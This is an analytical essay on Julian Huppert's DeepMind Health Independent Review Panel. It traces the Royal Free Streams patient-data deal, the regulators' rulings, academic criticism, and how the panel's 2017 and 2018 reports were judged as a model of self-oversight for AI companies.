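# Julian Huppert's DeepMind Health review panel as a model for oversight of AI companies

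## The Royal Free deal and the creation of the panel, 2015–2016

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel was a group of nine outsiders who examined the work of DeepMind Health from 2016 to 2018. This was the health business of DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, and it made software for hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The company picked the reviewers and paid their costs. The panel, chaired by former Member of Parliament Julian Huppert, had wide access to the company's work but no authority over it.

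The panel was a form of self-regulation, meaning rules and checks that a company adopts without being legally required to. People have since used its record as evidence in arguments about whether AI companies can usefully arrange their own oversight. Its history begins with a contract that Google signed with a London hospital group five months before DeepMind announced the panel.

### Streams and the information sharing agreement

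In July 2015 clinicians from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust approached DeepMind about software to help them treat acute kidney injury, sudden damage to the kidneys that is common among hospital patients and often has no symptoms at first. Doctors mostly detect it from a blood test that shows a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) explained in its first annual report that staff could take hours or even days to find time to check for those results, by which point the damage might be severe.

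DeepMind built a phone app, Streams, to shorten the delay. It used a standard formula that NHS England had introduced in 2014 to spot kidney injury from creatinine levels. When the formula flagged a patient, Streams sent an alert to a clinician's phone, together with earlier test results and relevant medical history. The version the hospital tested contained no AI. "To date, no machine learning has been involved in these projects," the company said at the launch, as quoted in The Next Web's *Google's first DeepMind AI health project is missing something* (2016).

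The contract covered much more than the app. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, signed the eight-page information sharing agreement with the Royal Free on behalf of Google UK Limited on 29 September 2015. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017), by a Cambridge legal researcher and a journalist, gives the fullest account of its terms. Besides kidney alerts, the agreement allowed for "real time clinical analytics, detection, diagnosis and decision support" across a range of conditions and organs. It also included plans for a trial platform, called Patient Rescue, that would supply analytics to NHS hospitals as a service. Powles and Hodson found no clause restricting the use of AI on the data or setting out how Google would keep the data separate from the other personal information it held. DeepMind had to delete its copy when the agreement expired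 at the end of September 2017 (MedCity News, 2016).

The Royal Free began transferring the records on 18 November 2015, according to its answer to a freedom of information request cited by Powles and Hodson, though the panel later gave the period as October to November. The records covered every admission, discharge and transfer at the group's hospitals since 2010, and every blood test result from the previous five years. They also included critical care and accident and emergency records, even for treatment unrelated to the kidneys, such as setting broken bones. All the records were in identifiable form, and nobody told the patients or asked for their consent. The number of patients involved is usually given as 1.6 million, but that is how many the Royal Free sees in a year, and Powles and Hodson treated the exact total as unknown.

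The agreement justified using so much patient history for an alert about one condition as a way "to aid service evaluation and audit of the new product", a line that the privacy campaigners medConfidential (2016) highlighted in their timeline of the deal. The hospital later gave a more clinical reason in the Royal Free Hospital's *Request for information* (2016), a letter from its medical director to the government's adviser on patient data. According to the letter, the NHS formula needs one year of creatinine results, but doctors treating kidney injury look further back, for example for earlier injuries or a past transplant. This plausibly explains why doctors want to see a patient's older records, but it less obviously justifies copying the records of everyone who had passed through the hospital since 2010.

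Streams was still a prototype at this stage. The Royal Free tested it three times between December 2015 and May 2016, for a week or less each time, and a hospital spokesman said that no more than six clinicians had used it in any one test. Before sending the data, the partners did not consult the data protection regulator or the bodies that oversee medical devices and health research. Powles and Hodson found only one outside check, an NHS self-assessment form on computer security.

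### What New Scientist revealed

DeepMind announced its health business and Streams on 24 February 2016. In its launch post, the company promised technology that would work with existing hospital systems "while absolutely protecting the confidentiality of patient data" (DeepMind, 2016). Powles and Hodson found no mention of the scale of the data transfer in the announcement, and medConfidential found no sign that anyone had publicly mentioned bulk historical records.

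The public also heard little about the partners' larger plans. On 28 January they had signed a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding for a broad partnership. In April the Royal Free published the minutes of a board meeting held on launch day, which described the partnership's purpose as developing "transformational analytics and artificial intelligence healthcare products". The memorandum became public only in June, after another freedom of information request.

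On 29 April 2016 the magazine *New Scientist* published the information sharing agreement, which it had obtained by the same route, with an article by Hodson on the amount of data involved. By 4 May the story was on the front page of the *Daily Mail*. A Google spokesperson told MedCity News that DeepMind had made "all this public" on its website two months earlier, and that Patient Rescue was an old name for Streams. The first claim is hard to reconcile with what Powles and Hodson and medConfidential found. The second may well be true, but renaming the project would not have narrowed what the contract permitted.

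The Royal Free's defence rested on some terms of British data law that recur in every later judgement of the affair. A **data controller** decides why and how personal data are used and carries most of the legal responsibility. A **data processor** handles the data on the controller's instructions. The Royal Free said that it was the controller and DeepMind only a processor. It also said that the data were used only for **direct care**, which roughly means the care of an identified patient. Clinicians may share records for direct care on implied consent, meaning without asking the patient each time, whereas research on identifiable records needs either explicit consent or special approval.

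The hospital argued that any past patient might return, and that a doctor using Streams without the full history could then do avoidable harm. medConfidential asked in reply what direct care purpose the data served for someone who had visited accident and emergency, never had a blood test and would not return. Powles and Hodson later disputed both the direct care argument and the claim that DeepMind was only a data processor. The Information Commissioner's Office ruled in *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust* (2017) that the hospital had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act.

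### Before the controversy, not after it

The Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel*, a notice for journalists, says DeepMind asked people to form the panel in June 2016 in response to criticism of its use of patient data. Research Professional News gave the same explanation when the panel closed.

DeepMind announced the panel with the rest of DeepMind Health in February 2016, nine weeks before the *New Scientist* article. Digital Health's *Google's AI outfit focuses on health tech*, a news report on the launch, describes a plan for independent reviewers to meet four times a year and scrutinise the company's NHS work, including its data sharing agreements. Accounts that put the article first are mistaken, but the order is easy to confuse because the panel first met in June, when the row was at its height, and Huppert wrote in early July that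 DeepMind had "recently" asked the members to serve.

The panel was not a response to the scandal, but DeepMind has overstated how early it came. Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that the company had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism", but the gap was only nine weeks. More importantly, by the time of the announcement the agreement was nearly five months old and DeepMind had held the records for three months, so no reviewer could have questioned the deal before it took effect.

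### How the panel worked

The terms below are from the panel's first year; some of its rules changed in 2018. Suleyman chose the members himself. He said he first chose the fields he wanted to cover, such as clinical outcomes and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and where they make mistakes), then looked for experts with a reputation for integrity who would not hold back, and that he had known none of them before. The nine members were Huppert, Mike Bracken, Martin Bromiley, Elisabeth Buggins, Eileen Burbidge, Richard Horton, Donal O'Donoghue, Matthew Taylor and John Tooke. Burbidge was a technology investor, Horton edited the medical journal *The Lancet* and Tooke was a professor of medicine.

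Members initially served for a year. They received travel expenses but no pay, "as a marker of independence". DeepMind gave them no rulebook. They elected Huppert as chair, set their own agenda and timetable, and had their own secretariat.

The panel's members also signed no non-disclosure agreement, which is unusual for outsiders given access to a technology company. Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers "took a little more convincing on this point". The two sides instead agreed on what he called a simple pledge, which the panel published. By Huppert's account, members could speak to the press however and whenever they wished. This freedom mattered more because they had what Huppert described as "almost unfettered" access, including to unredacted versions of contracts that the public could read only with parts blacked out.

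DeepMind provided a budget of £50,000 a year for the secretariat and for outside experts, whom the panel could hire without the company's approval. In its first year the panel commissioned work including a legal opinion from the law firm Mills & Reeve and security tests from a specialist company, and spent £59,315. DeepMind agreed to cover the difference and assured the panel that it would provide more money if needed. This was generous, but it meant the panel had to ask the company it was reviewing for money whenever an investigation cost more than planned.

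In return the panel had a single obligation, to publish an annual report.

The panel had no means of compelling the company to act. Its first report describes its position in some detail but includes no power to stop a project or make a recommendation binding. Huppert wrote only that the members hoped DeepMind Health would "respond constructively". Their leverage was the ability to embarrass the company publicly, in the annual report or in the press, and the company could decide how much embarrassment it was willing to tolerate.

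The division of legal responsibility also limited the panel's oversight. The panel reviewed DeepMind Health and had, in its own words, "no role in reviewing the actions of the Royal Free". Yet if the Royal Free was the data controller, as both partners maintained, the hospital was legally responsible for the decision to hand over the records. The panel could examine only DeepMind, which had received the data, on the most contested question of the affair.

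### Suleyman's reasons and the claim of novelty

In an introduction to the 2017 report, Suleyman wrote that DeepMind was working in healthcare without a road map and would make mistakes, and that the panel gave it a place to share them and start correcting them. He wanted people who would "yell at us", and he believed that opening a company to scrutiny changes how it behaves. On secrecy agreements, he argued that if DeepMind wanted the reviewers' trust, it should trust them. He wrote this after a year of bad publicity, so it is weaker evidence of what he intended in February 2016 than a document from that month would be. But it fits the terms he gave the panel, which a company trying to keep its reviewers quiet would not have offered.

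Huppert's own case for the panel had more to do with Google. He argued that DeepMind should meet a higher standard than other handlers of health data because it was so close to a company that "already reaches into every corner of our lives". He also argued that it was in DeepMind's interest to be seen meeting that standard, because its work would fail without public trust. He added that the panel knew of no other commercial organisation that had set up an independent panel like it. This claim was based on what the nine members had come across rather than on a survey, and a year later the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) named one similar body, the Guardian Council of the digital identity company Yoti.

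### The panel's first summer

The panel took up the Royal Free data almost at once. medConfidential had asked it whether Streams counted as direct care, and on 6 July 2016 Huppert put the question to Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient information. He wrote that the members had tried to decide for themselves but found the official definition too unclear. He suggested a third category between direct and indirect care for systems like Streams, with stronger safeguards such as logs of who had looked at the data and notices to patients.

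In *Request for information*, Caldicott (2016) forwarded her exchange with Huppert to the Royal Free. Her reply to him, dated 29 July, restated the existing definition, under which direct care concerns "an identified individual", and said that her latest review had received no evidence that it needed changing. She had not yet finished examining Streams and gave no view on it. The panel's first known intervention went to a public official rather than to the company. Huppert's question was sensible, but it treated the difficulty as a gap in the rules, whereas medConfidential thought a hospital and a company were stretching them.

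The Royal Free and DeepMind replaced the 2015 agreement on 10 November 2016, according to the National Data Guardian's *Freedom of Information Request* (2017). The new contracts were with DeepMind instead of Google UK, and DeepMind published them with some redactions. The panel wrote in its report that the change followed the criticism in *New Scientist* and other media, and did not claim any role in it.

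## Powles and Hodson's critique and DeepMind's reply, 2017–2018

Julia Powles and Hal Hodson submitted their article on the deal four days after DeepMind and the Royal Free replaced the 2015 contract, and the journal *Health and Technology* published it on 16 March 2017. It covers events up to October 2016. Only one paragraph is about the panel, which published nothing until July. The rest of the article shows that Powles and Hodson expected so little of the panel because they thought patients already had to take too much on DeepMind's word.

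### Promises and contracts

Powles and Hodson's main concern was that nothing binding limited DeepMind to kidney care, its publicly stated purpose. For example, DeepMind had promised that the data would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Powles and Hodson had no reason to doubt DeepMind's sincerity, but they found little or no legal basis for the promise in the agreement.

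DeepMind replied in a complaint to the journal dated 15 May 2017, which the editor, Kun (2018), printed in full in *Editorial DeepMind*. DeepMind pointed out that the 2015 agreement required it to follow the hospital's instructions and use the data only "to provide the services under this Agreement". This objection was fair, because Powles and Hodson had said there was no written evidence that DeepMind would act only on instructions. The agreement also kept the data inside the European Economic Area and limited access to staff appointed by DeepMind and Google UK.

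However, the strength of the clause depended on the instructions. Powles and Hodson (2018), in *Response to DeepMind*, reported that when Hodson requested the instructions under freedom of information law, the Royal Free could produce only the original agreement. Its description of the services covered tools for many conditions.

The campaign group medConfidential (2017) found another gap between DeepMind's public and private statements. DeepMind had told the press that it would need a research collaboration agreement with the Royal Free before doing any research, but it had told the Health Research Authority that it had the hospital's "full approval" for research on an anonymised copy of the data, subject to ethical approval. Both statements could be true, but DeepMind did not indicate in its press statement how far the plans had advanced.

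Powles and Hodson compared the deal's notice to patients with that of Connecting Care, a 2015 project to share records among health services around Bristol. Connecting Care's organisers wrote to everyone in the community and let them opt out. The Royal Free publicised an opt-out only in May 2016, after the press coverage. DeepMind answered that hospitals could not practically obtain consent for software on this scale. That may be right, but Connecting Care had not asked for consent in advance, and DeepMind did not explain why the Royal Free could not have written to patients too.

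Powles and Hodson's criticism of the partners for not approaching regulators has held up less well. They wrote that DeepMind skipped a required registration with the medical devices regulator before testing Streams on patients. In May 2017 the regulator said the tests had not needed registration, which Powles and Hodson found surprising but reported in their reply. They also criticised the hospital's privacy assessment, which began nine days after Google signed the contract and did not consider the historical records. DeepMind said it often makes sense to do such an assessment after the parties have agreed the terms, which explains the timing but not why the historical records were left out.

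### The "one in six" argument

Powles and Hodson tested the hospital's claim that it shared the records for direct care against its own statement that acute kidney injury affects "more than one in six in-patients". They reasoned that if DeepMind used the records only to monitor and treat kidney injury, as many as five in six patients had no direct care relationship that could justify the transfer. The partners would then have needed explicit consent, special approval or some other legal basis, and Powles and Hodson found none.

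The fraction is less exact than it looks. It describes in-patients, but the records also covered people who had only visited accident and emergency. It also counts only patients who develop kidney injury, while Streams was supposed to monitor others who might. Powles and Hodson acknowledged that the number was "very unclear" and that monitoring blurred the boundary, but they dropped these qualifications when they summed up their findings. *Private by default*, a 2025 law article, still uses the figure to suggest that DeepMind arguably did not need most of the data.

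Powles and Hodson's argument is stronger without the fraction. Like medConfidential, they pointed to people who had never had the relevant blood test or had left the hospital for good. They also pointed to people who had died, asking in 2018, "How, for instance, do dead patients need AKI [acute kidney injury] diagnosis?"

DeepMind replied that nobody can predict which patients will need an alert. A fit 25-year-old with appendicitis can develop kidney injury, as can an 80-year-old with a broken hip. DeepMind also repeated the hospital's point that any former patient might return. It compared Streams to the software in a family doctor's practice, where an outside supplier may store records for every registered patient, not just those currently in treatment.

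This is a good reason for a hospital to keep old records, and Powles and Hodson agreed that it should. They objected to an outside company holding a copy before any clinical need arose. They argued that DeepMind's reasoning would let the developer of any health app hold the records of everyone in the NHS, since anyone might fall ill. They also rejected the comparison with a general record system, because in its first year Streams was an alert app for one condition.

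Powles and Hodson suggested that DeepMind could wait to fetch a patient's history until the patient had a creatinine test. DeepMind called this clinically unsafe and said that the hospital's kidney specialists had told it to process five years of data on all patients. But the NHS formula for kidney alerts needs a creatinine result, so no patient could trigger an alert without the test. The suggestion therefore depended on whether the hospital's systems could supply the history fast enough afterwards, and neither side offered evidence on that. Powles and Hodson wrote that if the systems could not do it, "they ought to".

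DeepMind found the dates harder to defend. The Royal Free put Streams into regular use only in January 2017, so for 14 months the company held every patient's records while a handful of clinicians ran short tests. Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, also objected to this period. She wrote to the hospital in February that it had sent the data for testing on an inappropriate legal basis, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017). Her letter became public on 15 May, the day DeepMind sent its complaint to the journal.

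Royal Free London responded that the testing was over and that she had raised no issue with how Streams now worked. Her letter therefore supports Powles and Hodson on the first 14 months, but it does not settle whether an alert app in regular use may hold every patient's records.

### The paragraph on the panel

Powles and Hodson thought oversight of AI in healthcare was obviously desirable, but they called a self-appointed board "far from adequate in itself". They argued that because DeepMind had hand-picked the members, they were unlikely to disagree with the company on anything fundamental. The members took no salary, but they arguably received "reputational gain" from their association with a successful technology company. Denouncing the whole arrangement with the Royal Free would also have meant a considerable reversal. Powles and Hodson added that by the end of January 2017 the panel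 had published no account of its discussions and no member had publicly expressed concern about DeepMind's deals.

That silence is weak evidence, because the panel had been meeting for less than a year and had to produce only an annual report, and Huppert had already raised the direct care question in his letter to Caldicott. Concern for their reputations could also have given panel members a reason to be critical, since the editor of *The Lancet* probably had more to lose by endorsing a bad deal than to gain by being linked to DeepMind.

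The point about selection is harder to dismiss. Someone who believed Google should have no access to NHS records was unlikely to be invited, or to accept, although Suleyman may well have found the outspoken people he wanted.

Powles and Hodson wrote that, at best, the panel would supplement outside regulators. Its members might see internal data, check the company's privacy and security arrangements, and find out what employees thought. DeepMind saw the panel's role in much the same way, and King (2018) called it an "unusual and additional mechanism" in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*. Powles and Hodson feared that, at worst, the panel would create "a vacuum around truly independent and rightly skeptical critique". They did not explain how this would happen, but officials and journalists might leave hard questions to the panel, or DeepMind might respond to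 such questions by pointing to it.

The paragraph implies three predictions that the panel's later record can test:

- Members would criticise particular practices but not the Royal Free deal as a whole or DeepMind's place in the NHS. A call to end the deal or delete the records would count against this.
- If the best case held, the panel's reports would contain facts that outsiders could not have obtained for themselves.
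- If the worst case held, independent criticism would fade, or DeepMind would use the panel to deflect it.

A panel can uncover useful facts and still discourage other critics, so the best and worst cases could both come true. A good way to test whether the members were too close to DeepMind is to check whether other investigators reached harsher conclusions about the same conduct. Mild reports alone would not prove it, since the company might have deserved them. The prediction that the panel would crowd out other critics is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe what those critics would have written without the panel.

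### What they wanted instead

Powles and Hodson wanted the NHS and its partners to publish the purpose and terms of such deals, including what the company stood to gain, before committing patients' records to them. They thought promises about data belonged in contracts, and in 2018 they proposed a clause for every current and future DeepMind contract guaranteeing that the company had never connected patient data to Google accounts or services and never would. They also asked for an auditable account of how data, algorithms and money moved between DeepMind and its parent.

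Powles and Hodson also called for a "properly resourced and truly independent entity or entities". They especially wanted it to consider what the NHS should receive for its data, such as a stake in the resulting products or free use of them, and how automation would affect NHS staff. They thought two public bodies that a House of Commons committee had recommended, a Council of Data Science Ethics and a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, might do the job if they proved independent enough. They did not say what powers such a body should have.

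Powles and Hodson's own evidence showed how far public oversight had to improve. They wrote that more than a year after the deal began, no regulator had issued "any comment or pushback". A weak panel might still have been useful until public oversight improved, as long as nobody treated it as a reason to stop pressing the regulators.

### DeepMind's complaint and the panel

In a joint statement on the day the article appeared, DeepMind and the Royal Free said that it "completely misrepresents the reality" of how the NHS uses technology, according to Digital Health's *"Inexcusable" mistakes made in Google DeepMind and Royal Free NHS data deal* (2017). Powles and Hodson invited them to respond on the record, and two months later DeepMind sent a complaint alleging 37 factual errors or unsupported statements and ten breaches of the journal's guidelines. Three DeepMind clinicians and three of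 the company's advisers signed it, but no panel member did.

Many of the 37 points were disagreements about interpretation. For instance, DeepMind labelled as "factually incorrect" the claim that the amount of data went far beyond what kidney care required, which was the matter in dispute. Other points had more substance. Powles and Hodson admitted that they could have chosen a better word than "expertise" when they wrote that DeepMind had no health-specific expertise.

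DeepMind did not dispute the criticism of the panel. Its complaint mentioned the panel only in point 13, in response to the claim that its plans for data from across the NHS had "not yet received critical discussion". DeepMind listed conference talks, interviews, a public event for 150 people and the announcement that a "respected group of public figures" would review its work. The panel had no findings to cite, so DeepMind was using the panel's existence as evidence of openness. This was a small example of what Powles and Hodson had feared, though nearly all of the complaint was about the deal.

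Kun and his editorial board published both sides in April 2018. He rejected the complaint about the guidelines, saying that they were not strict rules and that the article had passed peer review. In his editorial, he did not rule on the 37 alleged errors.

The journal printed another letter from DeepMind, sent in July 2017 after the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled on the deal. As quoted by Powles and Hodson, DeepMind objected to their focus on a "now-superseded 2015 agreement" and said that the ICO had in part reached "completely different conclusions". It also rejected any suggestion of "illicit and illegal data mining". Powles and Hodson replied that they had never alleged this. They had not used those words, but in 2017 they had written of DeepMind's "quite possibly unlawful processing and repurposing of Trust-wide Royal Free data". They later explained that the repurposing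 referred only to Suleyman's plans, but this is a strained reading of the phrase.

By then, DeepMind had conceded part of the argument about accountability. On the day of the ICO ruling, it admitted that it had thought of its work as "technology for clinicians" rather than as something that should be accountable to patients and the public (DeepMind, 2017).

In their 2018 reply, Powles and Hodson accused DeepMind of favouring internal views and those of "self-selected advisors", meaning advisers DeepMind had chosen, while trying to discredit outsiders. They also called the panel "self-selected" and dismissed its first report in a single clause as more of the uncritical discussion that DeepMind usually received.

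Rosamund Snow, DeepMind's adviser on involving patients, recommended in 2016 that patients have influence at every level where clinicians did. Powles and Hodson approved of this advice and said that the company had conspicuously failed to act on it. Snow's case suggests that an adviser chosen by DeepMind could still be frank with it, and that the bigger problem was that her recommendations, like the panel's, were not binding.

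### Controller or processor?

The longest-running dispute was whether DeepMind was only a data processor or shared responsibility with the Royal Free as a joint data controller. The answer also determined how much of the deal fell within the panel's remit.

The contract described DeepMind as a processor, but under the law its actual role mattered more than the label. Powles and Hodson argued that DeepMind had considerable discretion over the records. It stored, structured and formatted them, and it was discussing infrastructure that could allow new uses of them. They cited an example in the ICO's guidance, where a car rental firm hires a tracking company to help recover its cars. The rental firm sets the overall purpose, but the tracking company is more than a processor because it uses its own secret knowledge to decide what data to collect and how to analyse them.

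DeepMind relied on the same guidance, which lists seven decisions that a controller should make, including what data to collect, about whom, for what purpose and how long to keep them. DeepMind said the Royal Free had made all seven. A processor may choose the computer systems and security measures, so DeepMind had some say over how the data were handled but not over the purpose for which they were used.

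The tracking example does not fit Streams very well, because by DeepMind's account the hospital's doctors chose the data, and the app analysed them with a published NHS formula. The missing instructions are better evidence for Powles and Hodson, as is Caldicott's October 2016 remark, which they quoted, that the contract "appears to contain elements of a data sharing agreement" between two controllers.

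The ICO treated DeepMind as a data processor. Powles and Hodson said that the ICO had simply accepted the company's description of itself and "made no positive finding". This is hard to reconcile with the Information Commissioner's letter to the hospital, quoted in A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, in which she described the relationship as "one of a data controller to a data processor". Powles and Hodson also objected that the ICO gave no evidence for this view, but that is a criticism of its reasoning, and its position was still clear. In 2018 Royal Free London published an audit by the law firm Linklaters, which also found that DeepMind worked under the hospital's direction. But the audit assessed the hospital's use of Streams at that time, under the new contracts.

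On 9 August 2018 the ICO (2018) was still asking Caldicott what she thought of the audit's approach to patient confidentiality, noting that her view "might be quite different". A later lawsuit on behalf of the 1.6 million patients did not resolve the controller question either. The claim was for misuse of private information, and *Private by default* explains that the High Court struck it out in 2023 because the patients had no realistic prospect of establishing a reasonable expectation of privacy.

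## The panel's two reports and how outsiders judged them, 2017–2018

On 3 July 2017 the ICO ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind patients' records to test Streams. The panel published its first annual report two days later. Its members had expected the regulator to rule first, but they wrote the report without knowing the outcome. Outsiders therefore compared the two documents, and the panel's report seemed mild next to the ICO's ruling.

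### The ruling and the legal opinion

According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the hospital had not told patients enough about the test. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their records. The ICO could fine a data controller up to £500,000, but it asked the Royal Free to sign an undertaking instead. The hospital, not DeepMind, had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and commission an outside audit.

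The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel called the use of Royal Free data the most important question it faced. It asked Peter Wainman, a technology lawyer at Mills & Reeve, whether DeepMind was a controller or a processor, whether it had breached the Data Protection Act or patients' confidence, and whether the redactions in its published contracts were appropriate. He could see the unredacted documents and request others. According to the panel's summary, he found that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor and found no evidence that it had breached confidence or its agreements with the hospital. The panel concluded that any legal problems with the testing were matters for the Royal Free, "and we will not comment further on them".

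This was legally defensible, since the panel had no remit over the hospital and the ICO had just taken the same view of DeepMind's role. But Wainman's answer settled only who was liable, not whether DeepMind should have accepted years of records on every patient to test an alert for one condition. The panel had insisted that DeepMind should meet a higher standard than other companies, and it could have applied that standard here without judging the Royal Free.

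The panel also left out relevant information it had. Its members had seen the letters between the partners and the regulators and noted that one had leaked to the media, but they did not mention that this letter contained Caldicott's objection to the legal basis for the testing. Newspapers had already printed the objection, so repeating it could hardly have prejudiced the ICO's investigation. The panel published its security, clinical and ergonomics reviews in full but gave only a summary of the legal opinion, so outsiders could not check Wainman's reasoning.

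The panel listed one concern about data law, the "lack of clarity" in the 2015 agreement, and added that the partners had since corrected it. Suleyman and King had gone further in their statement on the day of the ruling, admitting that DeepMind had made a mistake in not publicising its work in 2015. The panel did not list that mistake among its concerns.

### The security review and other commissioned work

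The panel did better on questions that its own experts could examine directly. It invited three security companies to bid and chose First Base Technologies, which spent two weeks testing DeepMind's systems and visited its data centre. First Base found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium severity:

| Area tested | Low | Medium | High or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams app for iPhone and iPad | 2 | 0 | 0 |
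| Interface between the app and DeepMind's servers | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Server set-up | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Data centre and software development | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The panel highlighted one of the low-severity problems, which was that Streams kept an access token on the clinician's device instead of asking for a regular login. A sophisticated attacker might exploit this, but the panel recognised that it could be a deliberate trade-off, since doctors in a hurry do not want to keep typing passwords. The medium-severity problem was that any user logged into certain servers could modify some of the files on them. In its reply, *Independent Reviewers*, DeepMind Health said that it controlled those logins so tightly that there was no material risk, but promised to reduce the number of such files.

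First Base looked only at systems that DeepMind controlled, so its findings do not cover the hospital's own security. They also do not show whether DeepMind should have held the records.

The clinical specialists the panel found through the medical Royal Colleges liked the technology but thought DeepMind had not always appreciated how hard it is to introduce a new system in a hospital. The ergonomics consultancy Hu-Tech made 12 recommendations, such as warning users when the app lost its signal, and noticed that clinicians could not use the screen in surgical gloves.

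The panel's sharpest criticism was that DeepMind's engagement with the general public was "less coherent or visible" than its work with patients, especially on the link with Google. Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017) presented this as the main message. The advice was useful, but the panel treated people's worries about Google largely as something for DeepMind to explain better.

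### How outsiders judged the first report

The panel wrote that it would have failed to keep its independence "if we are viewed as uncritical cheerleaders." The first reactions to its report were positive, including three collected by the Science Media Centre, which held the press briefing.

Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, praised the panel's access, its budget and the absence of non-disclosure agreements, and said other companies handling sensitive data should do the same. He also wanted an open application process for future members. Nicola Perrin, head of Understanding Patient Data, said the panel had "not been afraid to ask critical questions". Aisling Burnand, chief executive of the Association of Medical Research Charities, welcomed the panel's proposal for a protected space where companies and regulators could discuss data sharing early in a product's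 development.

Perrin declared that the report mentioned her organisation, which received funding from Wellcome, the Department of Health and other public bodies. Burnand declared that DeepMind had hosted an event for her association in February. These interests are modest, and the praise is limited more by what it covered. Shah and Burnand mostly commended the panel's design and one of its policy ideas, and neither assessed how the panel treated the Royal Free deal. Perrin did praise the panel's questioning, which the chapters on security, clinical matters and engagement support but the chapter on data law does not.

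medConfidential, which had complained to the regulators about the deal in 2016, was scathing. Its coordinator, Phil Booth, said that the reviewers had avoided criticising DeepMind by not "looking at all the things where DeepMind did anything wrong". He was right about the most important omission. medConfidential also had a good answer to the proposal that Burnand liked. The panel had written that there must be some way to test software without compromising confidential data, and medConfidential replied that such methods already existed and DeepMind had not used them. It pointed to a test environment from Cerner, a supplier whose system the Royal Free already used.

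Other parts of medConfidential's attack were unfair. It accused DeepMind of remaining "in clear breach" of privacy law, though the ICO's ruling was against the Royal Free. It complained that the reviewers had not thought the breaches worth mentioning, but they had finished writing before the ICO announced any. It had also called the report a "whitewash" in a bulletin of 30 June, before the panel published it. Booth was more justified in asking for evidence that doctors sent each other scans by Snapchat, since the panel had written only that they "may" do so and had named no source.

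Quartz also questioned how well the panel's members understood the company. At the press briefing, panel member Eileen Burbidge said that Streams used a "different kind" of AI. A DeepMind representative later told Quartz that she may have been "misspeaking", because the app used no AI. The panel's report is correct on this point in more than one place, so the mistake shows at most that one member was unclear about a basic fact.

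Huppert had told journalists that, in his "interpretation", DeepMind originally meant to apply AI to NHS services and stepped back when it saw the poor state of the data. Quartz asked Burbidge what the panel had learned about this from the company. She replied, "No, we didn't have conversations with DeepMind" about how its plans for the Royal Free had changed. Powles and Hodson had based much of their case on those plans, including the January 2016 memorandum of understanding. The panel could have asked the people who made the plans about them, but had not done so in a year of meetings.

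Quartz also spoke to Jon Baines, chair of the National Association of Data Protection Officers. He generally approved of the findings but thought DeepMind should add a data protection specialist to the panel, which had none.

### The second report: twelve principles and a missing business model

In June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel set out 12 principles for judging DeepMind, or any other health technology company, each year. Some restated familiar duties on privacy, security and safe design, but others went well beyond these. DeepMind was to obey "the letter and the spirit" of the law, including tax law, avoid excessive profits from the public sector, promote competition, share the benefits with those who supplied the data, and let staff raise concerns without fear.

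The principles gave later panels a standard, but the first assessment against them was weak. DeepMind assessed itself, and the panel printed the result without grading it. DeepMind did not mention tax in its answer on obeying the law, or the living wage in its answer on being a model employer. The panel's own chapters list the principles they cover, and none lists those on employment or on staff raising concerns.

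The panel was boldest in its chapter on DeepMind's business model. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* noted that DeepMind had done its NHS work largely for free, and the panel wanted to know how the company would eventually make money. The panel found no sign that DeepMind planned to sell patient data or use them for advertising, and the contracts it had read restricted how the company could use the data. DeepMind might instead learn in Britain and earn its profits abroad, build the brand of its parent company, Alphabet, attract customers to Google's cloud storage, or run the business out of altruism. After discussing the question with DeepMind in detail, the panel reported that the company had not yet decided.

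The panel had two further worries:

- **Control by Alphabet.** DeepMind had promised more than the law required, and the panel asked whether Alphabet or a new chief executive could simply cancel those promises. It urged DeepMind to entrench its separation from its parent. Huppert told Bloomberg that the commitments needed a binding, public form that would outlast Suleyman.
- **Monopoly power.** Hospitals might come to depend on Streams and find it too hard to leave, even if the price rose or the product fell behind. The panel took comfort from DeepMind's use of an open data standard, FHIR, which lets different suppliers' systems exchange records, and from its plan to build features as modules that hospitals could replace.

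The panel also examined DeepMind's well-known assurance that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". DeepMind's breast screening project was going to use a Google cloud service. The panel thought the arrangement secure but recognised that some people would conclude DeepMind had already broken its promise, so it asked the company to explain exactly what "connected" meant. Powles and Hodson had already wanted such promises made legally binding, and by 2018 the panel, whose members DeepMind had chosen, was asking for much the same.

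Huppert nevertheless told Bloomberg that DeepMind was doing "an excellent job overall".

### DeepMind's responses: changes and promises

In the second report, the panel also followed up on its 2017 recommendations. DeepMind had accepted most of them, though some of the changes it listed in response, such as the new Royal Free contract, predated the 2017 report.

| What the panel asked for in 2017 | DeepMind's reply in 2017 | Position in June 2018 |
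|---|---|---|
| Publish future public sector contracts | Promised to publish all NHS contracts | Had published the Taunton and Yeovil contracts |
| Fix the security weaknesses | Promised to address them all | Had made some fixes and planned others |
| Involve the Royal Colleges early | Had already met many of them | Had met those for physicians, surgeons and radiologists, among others |
| Develop a public engagement strategy | Planned two patient events and a clearer website | Had a user group of over 50 and had held a summit; website overhaul due in 2019 |
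| Consider the effects on performance management and litigation | Said Streams was no different from existing systems that time-stamp work | Said it had not designed Streams to manage performance, and could supply logs for legal cases |

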